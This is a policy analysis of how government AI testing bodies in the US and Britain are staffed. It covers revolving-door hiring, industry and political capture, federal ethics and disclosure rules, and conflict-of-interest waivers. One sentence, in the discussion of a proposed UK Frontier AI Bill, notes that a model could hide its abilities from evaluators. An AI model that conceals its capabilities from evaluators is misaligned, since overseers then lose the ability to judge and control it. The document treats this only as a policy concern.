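Several former officials have moved to AI companies. In October, Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, counted at least two former Trump administration officials who had taken senior roles at Anthropic that year and at least three at OpenAI. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the 2025 AI Action Plan, now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. In August, Beaty's *Tracking the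 Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) introduced the group's list of former Biden officials with ties to the industry. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that such hiring helps companies win lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

These moves show that companies value government experience, but not that anyone was lenient while in office. Most attention has gone to policy officials rather than the people who run tests. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that government service mostly reinforced their existing careers. A similar study of evaluators would be more useful here, but the US centre has had so few staff that firm conclusions would be hard to draw.

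The largest difference is probably in legal powers, not in staff careers. The SEC can take a company to court and the Patent Office can refuse a patent, but the US centre tests models only because companies let it. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access.

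A proposed Frontier AI Bill would require evaluation there, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that this would not be enough if a model could hide its abilities from evaluators.

This pressure falls on the whole agency, whatever terms its staff are hired on. A manager with a permanent job and no interest in working for a company may still soften a report so that the company submits its next model. The companies can also affect the centre's budget. ABC News reported that in 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, but an agency that needs companies to lobby for its funding has another reason to keep them happy.

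Private evaluators face similar problems. Companies either invite them in or pay them, and control the terms either way, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. That should give the evaluators much better access before a model's release, but people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. The arrangement also makes it harder to use private evaluators as a check on the US centre, since both depend on the same few companies.

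### How companies influence AI policy

Staff appointments are only one way companies can influence a government. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

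| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues included the revolving door in the list of channels of industry influence they showed the experts, but it was not among the six the experts named most often. Better appointment rules would therefore leave most of the channels open. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules designed to keep out competitors.

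The study records opinion from early 2024, before most of the events at the US centre. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger survey of the subject published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, sorted methods of influence into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, or breaking laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. The survey also found cases of the revolving door, such as that of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral.

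Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. The study counts news articles, so it shows which methods journalists report. A quiet change to a test would probably not appear in the count.

An agency that refuses to hire anyone from industry to avoid capture might become more dependent on companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. An agency with no one who has trained a frontier model may have to accept a company's explanation of a strange test result. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise inside government, which probably means hiring some people from industry.

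Groups other than AI companies also have an interest in the results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could try to sway a central regulator. They might welcome alarming findings. Their influence matters less for a team that measures whether a model can help make a pathogen than for an agency that decides where people may use AI, but it is a reason to look for bias in both directions.

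### Staff whose salaries come through outside organisations

An evaluator might also feel loyal to whoever pays them while they work in government. The main American dispute about this concerns White House policy staff under President Biden, not the US centre.

Jason Matheny, who held senior White House technology posts in 2021 and 2022, used an IPA assignment to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), almost all of CSET's funding then came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first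 funding round, in early 2021.

Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had already complained to federal agencies about AI fellows and other staff who came in through such arrangements. He said there were reasonable concerns that these staff were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". He believed large AI companies were using them to pursue an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

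Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical requirement, and that he took instructions only from Biden and senior White House aides. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He added that Congress had created IPA assignments to bring technical academics into government, and pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used them to hire AI experts.

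The payment records support Buchanan on one important point. Georgetown kept him on its payroll, but the government reimbursed it every month for his salary and benefits, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his government work, at least directly. The export limits are also weak evidence of influence. Anthropic and Buchanan may have supported them for the same national security reasons, and, as the Examiner acknowledges, a foundation may fund people because it already agrees with them.

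Cruz's concern still applies when the government pays. A foundation that funds most of the experts in a small field strongly affects who is available to recruit, even if it never instructs them. Someone on loan may also expect to return to an institution that needs the foundation's next grant. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He would no longer profit personally, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

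An AI testing agency would benefit from knowing who pays for each loaned evaluator and whether the home institution's funders own shares in a company the evaluator will test. Even with such a conflict, the evaluator might be the best available, and could work on other companies' models. The risk of capture is much greater if a funder pays the salary and has a stake in the result than if a university merely processes the payroll.

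### An evaluator with an unwelcome result

Political capture is harder to study than industry capture because officials rarely leave a record of asking an agency to change a finding, so researchers have looked instead at how agencies handle information. In *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, Abby Wood and David Lewis (2017) found that more politicised agencies were slower to answer requests from Congress and the public. The analysis of congressional requests that Moynihan describes suggests the same.

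Appointees may delay responses to information requests because they want to hide something, but also because they are inexperienced or have other priorities. The evidence suggests that heavy use of appointees can make it harder for outsiders to learn what an agency knows, but it does not show that appointees change technical results.

The pressure on an evaluator to soften a result depends on how much they could lose and how much an honest report raises the chance of losing it. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost of honesty. The table uses invented probabilities. Its first three rows describe a biologist whose government job is worth $50,000 a year more to them than their next-best option. The last describes an engineer who hopes to spend four years at the company being tested, earning $300,000 a year more than in government.

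| Situation | Possible loss | Added chance of losing it | Expected cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected post, three more years expected | $150,000 | 2 points | $3,000 |
| At-will post, three more years expected | $150,000 | 30 points | $45,000 |
| Term post, two-year extension due soon | $100,000 | 50 points | $50,000 |
| Any post, hoping for a job at the company | $1.2 million | 5 points | $60,000 |

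Job protection greatly reduces what the biologist stands to lose, but it doesn't affect the engineer's hopes of a company job. Even a small chance of offending a future employer can matter when the salary is so large. The calculation leaves out conscience and professional reputation, which probably stop many people from softening a report even with these amounts at stake.

At-will evaluators can feel pressure to soften their findings even if no one threatens them. If a colleague loses their job soon after an awkward report, the rest of the team may suspect that the report was the reason, even if the two events were unrelated. They might then choose a milder headline result or describe a clear danger as uncertain. No one outside the team would be able to distinguish these changes from ordinary scientific caution.

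A term employee faces the greatest pressure in the months before a renewal decision. Companies release models so often that an evaluator will probably have a contentious result during those months. An agency could reduce the pressure by deciding on renewals a year in advance, or by giving the decision to a panel that has no say over the agency's reports. It could also let evaluators attach a signed dissent to a report, so that later readers could see what the team disagreed about.

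Researchers could look for the effect by comparing reports that evaluators wrote shortly before a renewal decision with reports they wrote at other times, much as the patent study compared each examiner's treatment of different firms. This would require many reports, a record of who wrote each one and access to unpublished drafts, and the US centre may be too small to produce enough reports.

Leaders can still pressure protected staff by giving them dull work, withholding bonuses or moving them to another team. They can also refuse to publish an evaluator's report, as they did in June 2026. Political pressure can push findings in either direction. The administration's hostility to Anthropic, which reportedly contributed to Collin Burns's removal, could have encouraged staff to be harsh on the company's models as easily as a friendlier administration might encourage them to be lenient.

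### Exposure by type of appointment

No study has compared AI evaluators under different types of appointment, so the ratings in the table are rough. "Evidence" means research on other agencies supports the entry, and "inference" means the entry follows only from the terms of the appointment and the arguments above.

| Appointment | Exposure to industry capture | Exposure to political capture |
|---|---|---|
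| Career or Schedule A post with full protection | Moderate. **Evidence**, but mixed: patent examiners favoured future employers, while SEC lawyers who left were often tougher | Low for individual findings, though leaders can block publication. **Inference** |
| Renewable term | Moderate to high, because the holder may soon need another job. **Inference** | High before each renewal decision. **Inference** |
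| Single term without renewal | Moderate to high, for the same reason. **Inference** | Low after the first year. **Inference** |
| Schedule Policy/Career | Moderate, and higher if insecurity makes staff look for outside jobs. **Inference** | High, because leaders can dismiss at will. **Inference** |
| Political appointment | Moderate to high, since companies recruit former officials. **Inference** | High. **Evidence** on slow and uneven release of information; **inference** on test results |
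| IPA assignment | Low to high, depending on who funds the home institution and what they own. **Inference** | Moderate, because the government can end the loan but the person usually has a job to return to. **Inference** |
| Consultant who keeps a company salary | High if the work affects that company or its rivals. **Inference** | Moderate, because the agency can stop using the person but does not control their main income. **Inference** |

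## What each kind of appointee must disclose and give up

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to hope that its models pass. Federal law requires many officials to report their finances, bars all employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and limits what they may do for a new employer after they leave. Career and term evaluators follow the same rules, but the rules differ greatly between junior and senior staff, and between full-time employees and people who serve part-time or through a contractor.

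### Who can read the forms

The US centre's technical recruits report their finances confidentially on Office of Government Ethics (OGE) Form 450. The office oversees conflict-of-interest rules for the executive branch. NIST required the cyber specialist it sought in February 2026 to file the form within 30 days of starting work and every year after that, and it set the same terms for the centre's manager of partnerships with frontier companies.

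Most political appointees, and career officials above a pay threshold, file OGE Form 278e instead of Form 450, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Financial Disclosure*. Anyone can ask to read a 278e, while a Form 450 normally goes only to the agency's ethics officials and sometimes the employee's supervisor.

The two forms also require different amounts of detail. People who file a Form 278e give the value of each holding within a band and report later trades on a separate form. People who file a Form 450 name their holdings but don't give their value. An ethics official at the Commerce Department could learn from an evaluator's Form 450 that the evaluator owned shares in an AI company, but would have to ask whether they were worth $5,000 or $5 million.

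Public reports let outsiders look for conflicts that an agency has missed or ignored. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked an inspector general to investigate Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, over his shares in a company that was a partner in the US Tech Force. In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, the group valued his sales at between $1.7 million and $3.5 million, a range that probably reflects the bands on the public form. The complaint doesn't prove wrongdoing, but no outsider could make a similar one about an evaluator at the US centre without a leak.

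A senior official who serves only briefly may also not have to disclose their finances publicly. A public filer who serves 60 days or fewer in a calendar year need not file an annual report for that year, under the rules in CustomsMobile's *General requirements, filing dates, and extensions*. The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* has a similar exception for the report officials file when they leave. Collin Burns left the US centre too soon to have to file a departure report, even if his post required public filing.

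Federal law normally requires excepted staff in confidential or policy-making posts to file public financial reports, so many of the 8,000 people whom President Trump moved into Schedule Policy/Career would have had to disclose their finances. The ethics office's *Guidance on Financial Disclosure Filing Extensions for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026) first gave them more time to file. In July, its rule *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) preserved each post's earlier filing status. The office reasoned that this should not harm the government's integrity or public confidence, which is plausible because the employees' duties had not changed. But the government now treats the same jobs as policy-making for dismissal appeals and as ordinary career jobs for public financial disclosure.

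### The ban on acting in one's own interest

Section 208 of the federal criminal code applies to every employee, whichever form they file. It bars them from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group such as frontier model developers. A wilful breach is punishable by up to five years in prison.

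The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that the ban covers shares owned by an employee's spouse or minor child as well as the employee's own. The ban also covers the interests of any outside employer, including a nonprofit, and those of a company once the employee starts negotiating for a job there.

A pre-release test of one company's model is almost certainly a particular matter. The result may not directly affect the company's value, because the US centre cannot block a release and now publishes almost nothing. But the government could act on a result, for example by restricting exports, as it briefly did with Anthropic's models. A cautious ethics official would therefore keep anyone who owns shares in the company off the test.

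An employee with a conflict can stay out of the matter, which lawyers call recusal, or sell the holding. Diversified funds are exempt, as are small holdings of publicly traded shares, with a traditional limit of $15,000 for a matter involving a particular company. The exemptions for shares don't cover unlisted companies, stock options or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. An evaluator with $10,000 of Alphabet shares might therefore be free to test a Google model, while a colleague with $1,000 of shares in an unlisted AI company could not test that company's model.

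The official who appointed the employee can also waive the ban in writing, after deciding that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The public can ask for a copy of the waiver, though the agency may remove private details.

The ethics office can issue a certificate that lets an employee who has to sell assets postpone the capital gains tax. The employee must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Special government employees do not qualify.

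Employees who sell their shares in a former employer still face restrictions. For a year after leaving the company, they should not work on a matter in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises it. This rule is awkward for short appointments, because a year is half of a two-year term.

### Limits after leaving

Section 207 of the same code limits what former employees may do. They may take a job with any company, including one whose models they tested, but may never represent it before the government in a specific matter that they worked on personally and substantially. Former supervisors may not represent it for two years in matters that were under their responsibility during their last year of service. The section also contains the one-year ban on senior officials contacting their former agency.

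An evaluator who tested a company's new model could thus join the company the next day and help train its next model, but could not argue with the US centre about that test. Some employers are more cautious. LawAI reports that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advise staff who work on a matter for the government that they cannot have any involvement in it when they return. LawAI suspects this advice goes further than the law requires, but it could still deter academics from serving briefly in government.

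The table shows how the rules vary. All the entries are general, since an agency can add stricter rules of its own.

| Appointment | Financial report | Ban on acting in one's own interest | Outside pay for government work | Limits after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or term employee | Confidential or none, unless senior | Applies | Not allowed | Lifetime ban on representing others in the same matter; one-year contact ban if senior |
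| Schedule Policy/Career | Same as before the post moved | Applies | Not allowed | As for other career staff |
| Senior political appointee | Public | Applies | Not allowed, with tight limits on other earned income too | Lifetime ban, and normally the one-year contact ban |
| IPA assignment | Usually confidential | Applies, and includes the home institution's interests | Home institution may pay the salary | Generally as for employees |
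| Special government employee | Usually confidential; public for some senior posts | Applies, unless waived | Allowed | Lifetime ban; one-year contact ban only after 60 days in a senior post |
| Contractor's staff | Generally none | Generally does not apply, though the contract may set similar terms | Contractor pays | Generally none |

The gap for contractors matters because they may work beside government evaluators. LawAI notes that agencies must still prevent company-level conflicts of interest, such as an unfair advantage in winning later contracts. But the federal conflict statute generally would not stop a contractor's engineer from testing a model made by a company whose shares they own. The US centre could forbid this in its contracts.

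Someone on loan from an evaluation nonprofit should not help the centre decide whether to hire that nonprofit, because their home institution's interests count as their own. They could probably test a model from a company that had paid the nonprofit for earlier work, unless the result would affect a current or expected contract.

### No presidential pledge

Presidents Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden all imposed ethics pledges by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). In his first term, Trump required appointees to promise not to lobby the government for five years. Biden's pledge, in the White House's *Executive Order 13989* (2021), kept appointees out of matters involving a former employer for two years and barred them from taking payments that companies gave only to people entering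 government.

Trump revoked Biden's ethics pledge on the first day of his second term and did not replace it (Campaign Legal Center, *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*). Watchdog groups urged him to bring one back, and one called the change "somewhat hypocritical" (Washington Examiner, *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*). The Office of Government Ethics had listed no guidance on a new pledge by August 2026, so none appears to be in force.

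This makes no difference to most evaluators, because the pledges covered political appointees. It matters more for a politically appointed director of the US centre who comes from an AI company. That director must now stay out of the company's affairs for one year instead of two, and the agency can waive this requirement.

### An engineer leaves a frontier company

Suppose an engineer at an unlisted AI company holds shares worth $2 million, which have gained $1 million since the engineer received them. The company has also promised $1.2 million in stock units, which will vest (become the engineer's property) in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The engineer could join the US centre on a two-year term, advise it as a special government employee, or become a senior political appointee.

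| | Term employee | Special government employee | Senior political appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer files | Form 450 | Usually Form 450 | Form 278e and reports of later trades |
| What the public can see | Only a waiver, if there is one | Usually only a waiver, if there is one | Former employer, holdings in value bands, and trades |
| Vested shares | Sell, or stay out of matters affecting the company | Same, but with no tax relief on a sale | Same, though keeping them could make the job unworkable |
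| Unvested units | Normally lost on resigning | Can keep vesting while the engineer stays employed | Normally lost on resigning |
| Company salary | Stops | Can continue | Stops |
| After leaving government | May not represent anyone over a test they worked on | Same | Same, plus a year without contacting the centre for others |

**As a term employee**, the engineer is subject to the criminal ban from the first day, up to a month before the disclosure form is due. If they resign from the company, they lose the units, and that conflict disappears. The company might offer to vest the units early instead, but if it did so after the engineer joined the government, the payment could count as illegal extra pay for government work. Early vesting worth more than $10,000 could also keep the engineer out of matters involving the company for two years, the whole term, unless the company already had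 a policy of doing the same for other departing staff.

The engineer could keep the shares and test only other companies' models. Unlisted shares are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so the engineer might have to keep them. If the engineer did sell, a tax certificate would postpone about $200,000 in federal tax, at the top 20 percent rate on long-term gains. Even after selling, the engineer would normally need permission to work on the old company's models during the first year.

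The limits apply again near the end of the term. When the engineer begins job talks with a company, they have to stop working on matters that affect it. Talks with three frontier companies at once could leave the engineer with little to test.

**As a special government employee**, the engineer could keep the company job and its salary, provided the centre expected them to stay within the 130-day limit. This would solve the pay problem but worsen the conflict of interest. The engineer would still work for the company, so its interests would count as their own even if they sold every share, and they would need a waiver to test its models. Rival companies might also object to a competitor's employee examining their unreleased models, so the engineer might be most useful designing general methods.

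**As a senior political appointee**, the engineer would have to explain these interests in public. An evaluator with colleagues can stay out of one company's affairs, but doing so would badly weaken a director, who has to negotiate with every major developer. The director would probably have to sell the shares or obtain a waiver, which the public could then compare with the disclosure form.

### Keeping company stock while in government

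The engineer might take unpaid leave from the company instead of resigning. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that recruits to the US Tech Force could do this while stock units they already held continued to vest. Under the invented figures, the engineer would receive $400,000 of stock a year, about twice the highest salary at the US centre, or $800,000 over a two-year term.

The legal difficulty was section 209, which bans outside pay for federal work. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), the department reasoned that the company had awarded the units for earlier work, on a schedule that did not depend on government service. The company also had to treat people on other kinds of leave similarly. A new grant during the government job could be illegal, and the department advised companies to make any discretionary grants before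 deciding whom to nominate.

The opinion doesn't fit the US centre well. It concerns a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, and an employee who works on separate technology projects and doesn't make policy. It does not consider start-ups, whose stock plans may work differently. The lawyers also warned that a company's close dealings with a relatively small agency could be a problem, and the centre is very small and deals constantly with a few companies.

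The department also assumed that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. But in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been a "no-go" under Bush. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still depend on an outside employer.

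OPM expected the programme's 100-plus managers to be the main users of the arrangement. The programme's partner companies include OpenAI and xAI. A manager from OpenAI could probably improve software at the Department of Agriculture without much conflict of interest, but they would be a poor choice to test OpenAI's models or advise on how strictly the government should test rival companies.

### David Sacks and his waivers

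David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, is the best-known recent example of an appointee subject to light rules. He was a special government employee until he resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. The government did not pay him, and he could keep working in private industry.

To take the job, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. As a special government employee, he could not use the tax certificate, so he would have owed tax on any gains without the usual deferral.

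The White House granted Sacks two waivers in March 2025. One allowed him to work on matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as the White House counsel, David Warrington, put it (quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*). The other covered AI. The White House argued in the waivers that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields. It said the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

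The quoted permission in Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver covers policies for the whole industry but not decisions about a single company, so the waiver was narrower than "blanket", The Lever's word for it, suggests. This limit may have made little practical difference, because most of Sacks's job was setting policy for whole industries.

Critics doubted that his remaining interests were small. Public documents showed that he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. The number of investments is limited evidence of the size of his interests, because it includes the firm's holdings and doesn't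 reflect what each investment is worth.

A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website made the stronger criticism that Sacks's Form 278e was not publicly available, so nobody outside the government could check the facts in the waiver. A decision that depends on the size of someone's investments is hard to defend if the public cannot see them. Trump had also dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver, so the public had less reason to trust that anyone independent had checked it.

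In September 2025, Democratic lawmakers asked whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) pointed out that any day with more than minimal work counts. If he started on inauguration day, he would have had to average fewer than four days a week to still be within the limit that September. But exceeding it would not have automatically ended his status. LawAI cites ethics office guidance that people keep the status for the rest of the year if the agency honestly estimated their workdays at the start. The lighter rules can therefore apply for a full year before an agency has to reconsider someone's status.

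Sacks could help set policy for the whole AI industry because his employer had waived the rule that barred the engineer in the example from testing one company's model while holding its shares. Waivers may sometimes be necessary to get good advice. But the people who grant them are often the people who most want the adviser, and the ethics rules are weakest where an adviser has the president's support.

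### Recruitment and secrecy

Many people argue that strict rules keep the most qualified people out of government. *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump's Silicon Valley backers joining government* (Albergotti 2024) reported that the need to sell investments was holding up talks with several technology figures. LawAI expects AI experts to resist selling shares in order to serve for a few weeks or months. Kevin Hennecken, an adviser to the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), argued in the agency's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone OPM wanted from the private sector would have substantial deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable.

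The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes partly from an agency that wanted looser rules. No one knows how many AI engineers have turned down a federal job because of the ethics rules and how many because of the salary. In the example, the engineer's largest loss is the $1.2 million in units, which results from the company's own rules about resignation. Ethics law adds the duty to sell the shares or avoid certain work, and the tax certificate reduces the cost of selling. The rules probably deter fewer people from full-time evaluator jobs than the pay gap does.

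The rules are a greater obstacle for people who serve briefly or hold unlisted shares. An expert who wants to help for three weeks in an emergency may be unable to sell their shares in time. The centre could still use that person if it kept them away from their own company's models and from confidential information about that company's rivals. LawAI suggests arranging such barriers in advance. They would work better in a team whose members came from several companies than in one where the only biology specialist had a conflict of interest.

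Confidential filing hides conflicts from the public, though not from the agency. Some privacy is justified because evaluators are fairly junior, and publishing their debts and investments could deter applicants or help someone pressure them. But the officials who review the forms work for the Commerce Department, which is also the industry's main contact in government. Outsiders would struggle to find out if these officials were too lenient.

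The centre could state in each report whether anyone who worked on it held shares in the developer or had worked there in the previous year, and whether anyone had received a waiver. Readers would learn about the conflicts that matter most without seeing anyone's full finances. Publishing every evaluator's Form 450 would probably be excessive. While the centre is not publishing its reports, it could give the same statement to Congress.

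Neither form would reveal that an evaluator hopes to work for the company later, and the criminal ban applies only once job negotiations begin. Disclosure therefore controls the influence of a former employer better than that of a company the evaluator hopes to join.

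## How Britain and the European Union staff their AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff since 2023 and has continued through a change of governing party and a change of prime minister. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can offer contracts of up to six years but has had more trouble recruiting. In both places, politicians have less control over individual staff than American law now gives a president. The British case suggests that a government can have both expertise in frontier AI and continuity, although a large budget and political support explain part of its success.

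### Hiring outside open competition in Britain

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can make exceptions. These initially last up to two years, according to a letter from the commission's head to government departments (Stuart, 2024). The commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

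The institute approached the commission in 2024 because the researchers it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "class approvals". The institute could appoint a small number of specialists without open competition if the type of role and the selection process met agreed conditions. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, then raised the number of exceptions the department could make. It also publishes the exceptions it approves in the more senior pay bands.

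Class approvals work much like direct-hire authority in the United States, except that a regulator outside the department checks how managers use them. Such a check might have addressed the complaint at NIST that managers had rushed Paul Christiano's hiring. However, the favourable account of the pilot comes from the commission itself, and it does not show how many of the institute's evaluators were hired this way.

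Britain also recruits from a much larger pool than the US centre, which hires only American citizens. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. This advantage is smaller for classified work, because the middle level of security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten.

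### Staff numbers and pay

In February 2024 the institute and the government's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials, according to a parliamentary answer by Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*. By August 2025 the institute alone had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A June 2026 recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, gives about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical.

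The total may have fallen because policy and support staff left, or the two counts may treat contractors and people on secondment differently. Either way, the technical team seems to have grown. The institute uses secondments and consulting contracts as well as ordinary employment, but neither its careers page nor the June notice shows how many people work under each arrangement or what share leave each year.

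Technical staff receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary. The allowance is ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. This lets the institute pay scarce engineers more without raising the base salary for the grade. The careers page gives no amounts. For comparison, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised a non-technical strategy post at £54,415, plus £15,764 towards a pension.

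The director's salary range was £100,000 to £162,500, or about $135,000 to $219,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. The top of that range is only a little above the $197,200 that the US centre could offer a cyber specialist. Britain's advantage over the US centre may therefore come less from higher pay per person than from being able to afford more staff and from lower private salaries outside the United States.

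### Two changes of prime minister

Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024, less than a year after a Conservative government set up the institute. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had worked in the previous prime minister's office, but he was a civil servant and kept his post. The new government promoted him in August 2025 to oversee AI policy, including the institute, according to his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Nate Burnikell, head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, also stayed and is now chief strategy officer (*Nate Burnikell*).

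UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member, left a month after the election. He had advised the government for two years, a common length of stay for a specialist, so the timing alone is weak evidence that he left for political reasons.

In February 2025 Labour replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security", which Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament better reflected the focus on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)). He did not need an act of Parliament to do this. British staff can keep their jobs through a change of government, but the institute's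 name and place in government are about as easy to change as the US centre's.

The move could also expose the institute to political pressure, a concern critics also raise about the US centre reporting to the White House. But the institute's leaders were still addressing the public in November, when they published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

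Britain and the United States have differed in how they treat people with politically unwelcome connections. Henry de Zoete had been a Conservative special adviser and digital director of the campaign to leave the EU, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). He led the work of setting up the institute as the prime minister's AI adviser, a role he left in July 2024 (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). Labour brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time civil servant. In August it named him director of the institute (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). The American administration reportedly removed Collin Burns within days because he had worked for Anthropic.

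A sceptic could fairly say that de Zoete is a political insider who took a job meant for a neutral official. Under the June notice, candidates were to compete on merit, with a panel interview and an exercise involving staff. These steps make favouritism harder but cannot rule it out.

The institute's leaders have not stayed long. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director between Ilott and de Zoete (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving after two years to move back to California for family reasons. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in September 2026, citing personal circumstances. A strategy principal left the next month to run a charity (Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF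 Appoints First CEO*).

Secure jobs did not prevent these departures, but several of those who left kept a connection with the institute. Ilott moved to a job above it, Irving remained an adviser, and Leung became vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute therefore lost less than a list of departures suggests, because successors can still ask these people why a test works as it does. The notice for a new director included a non-binding commitment to three years in post, meant to lengthen stays.

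Irving's account also supports the argument that specialists stay where people use their work. He left Google DeepMind for the institute, and within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of an international agreement on AI safety. He found that good results persuaded officials to ease government restrictions on the institute over time. He likes the institute and was recruiting for it when he wrote this, so his view is probably more favorable than average.

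### British rules on outside interests

British civil servants must tell their department about any shares or business interests that they could further through their official position, including those of a spouse or child. The department can then require them to sell. These rules are a condition of employment, whereas the American ban is a criminal law, so British managers have more room for judgment, including room to be lenient.

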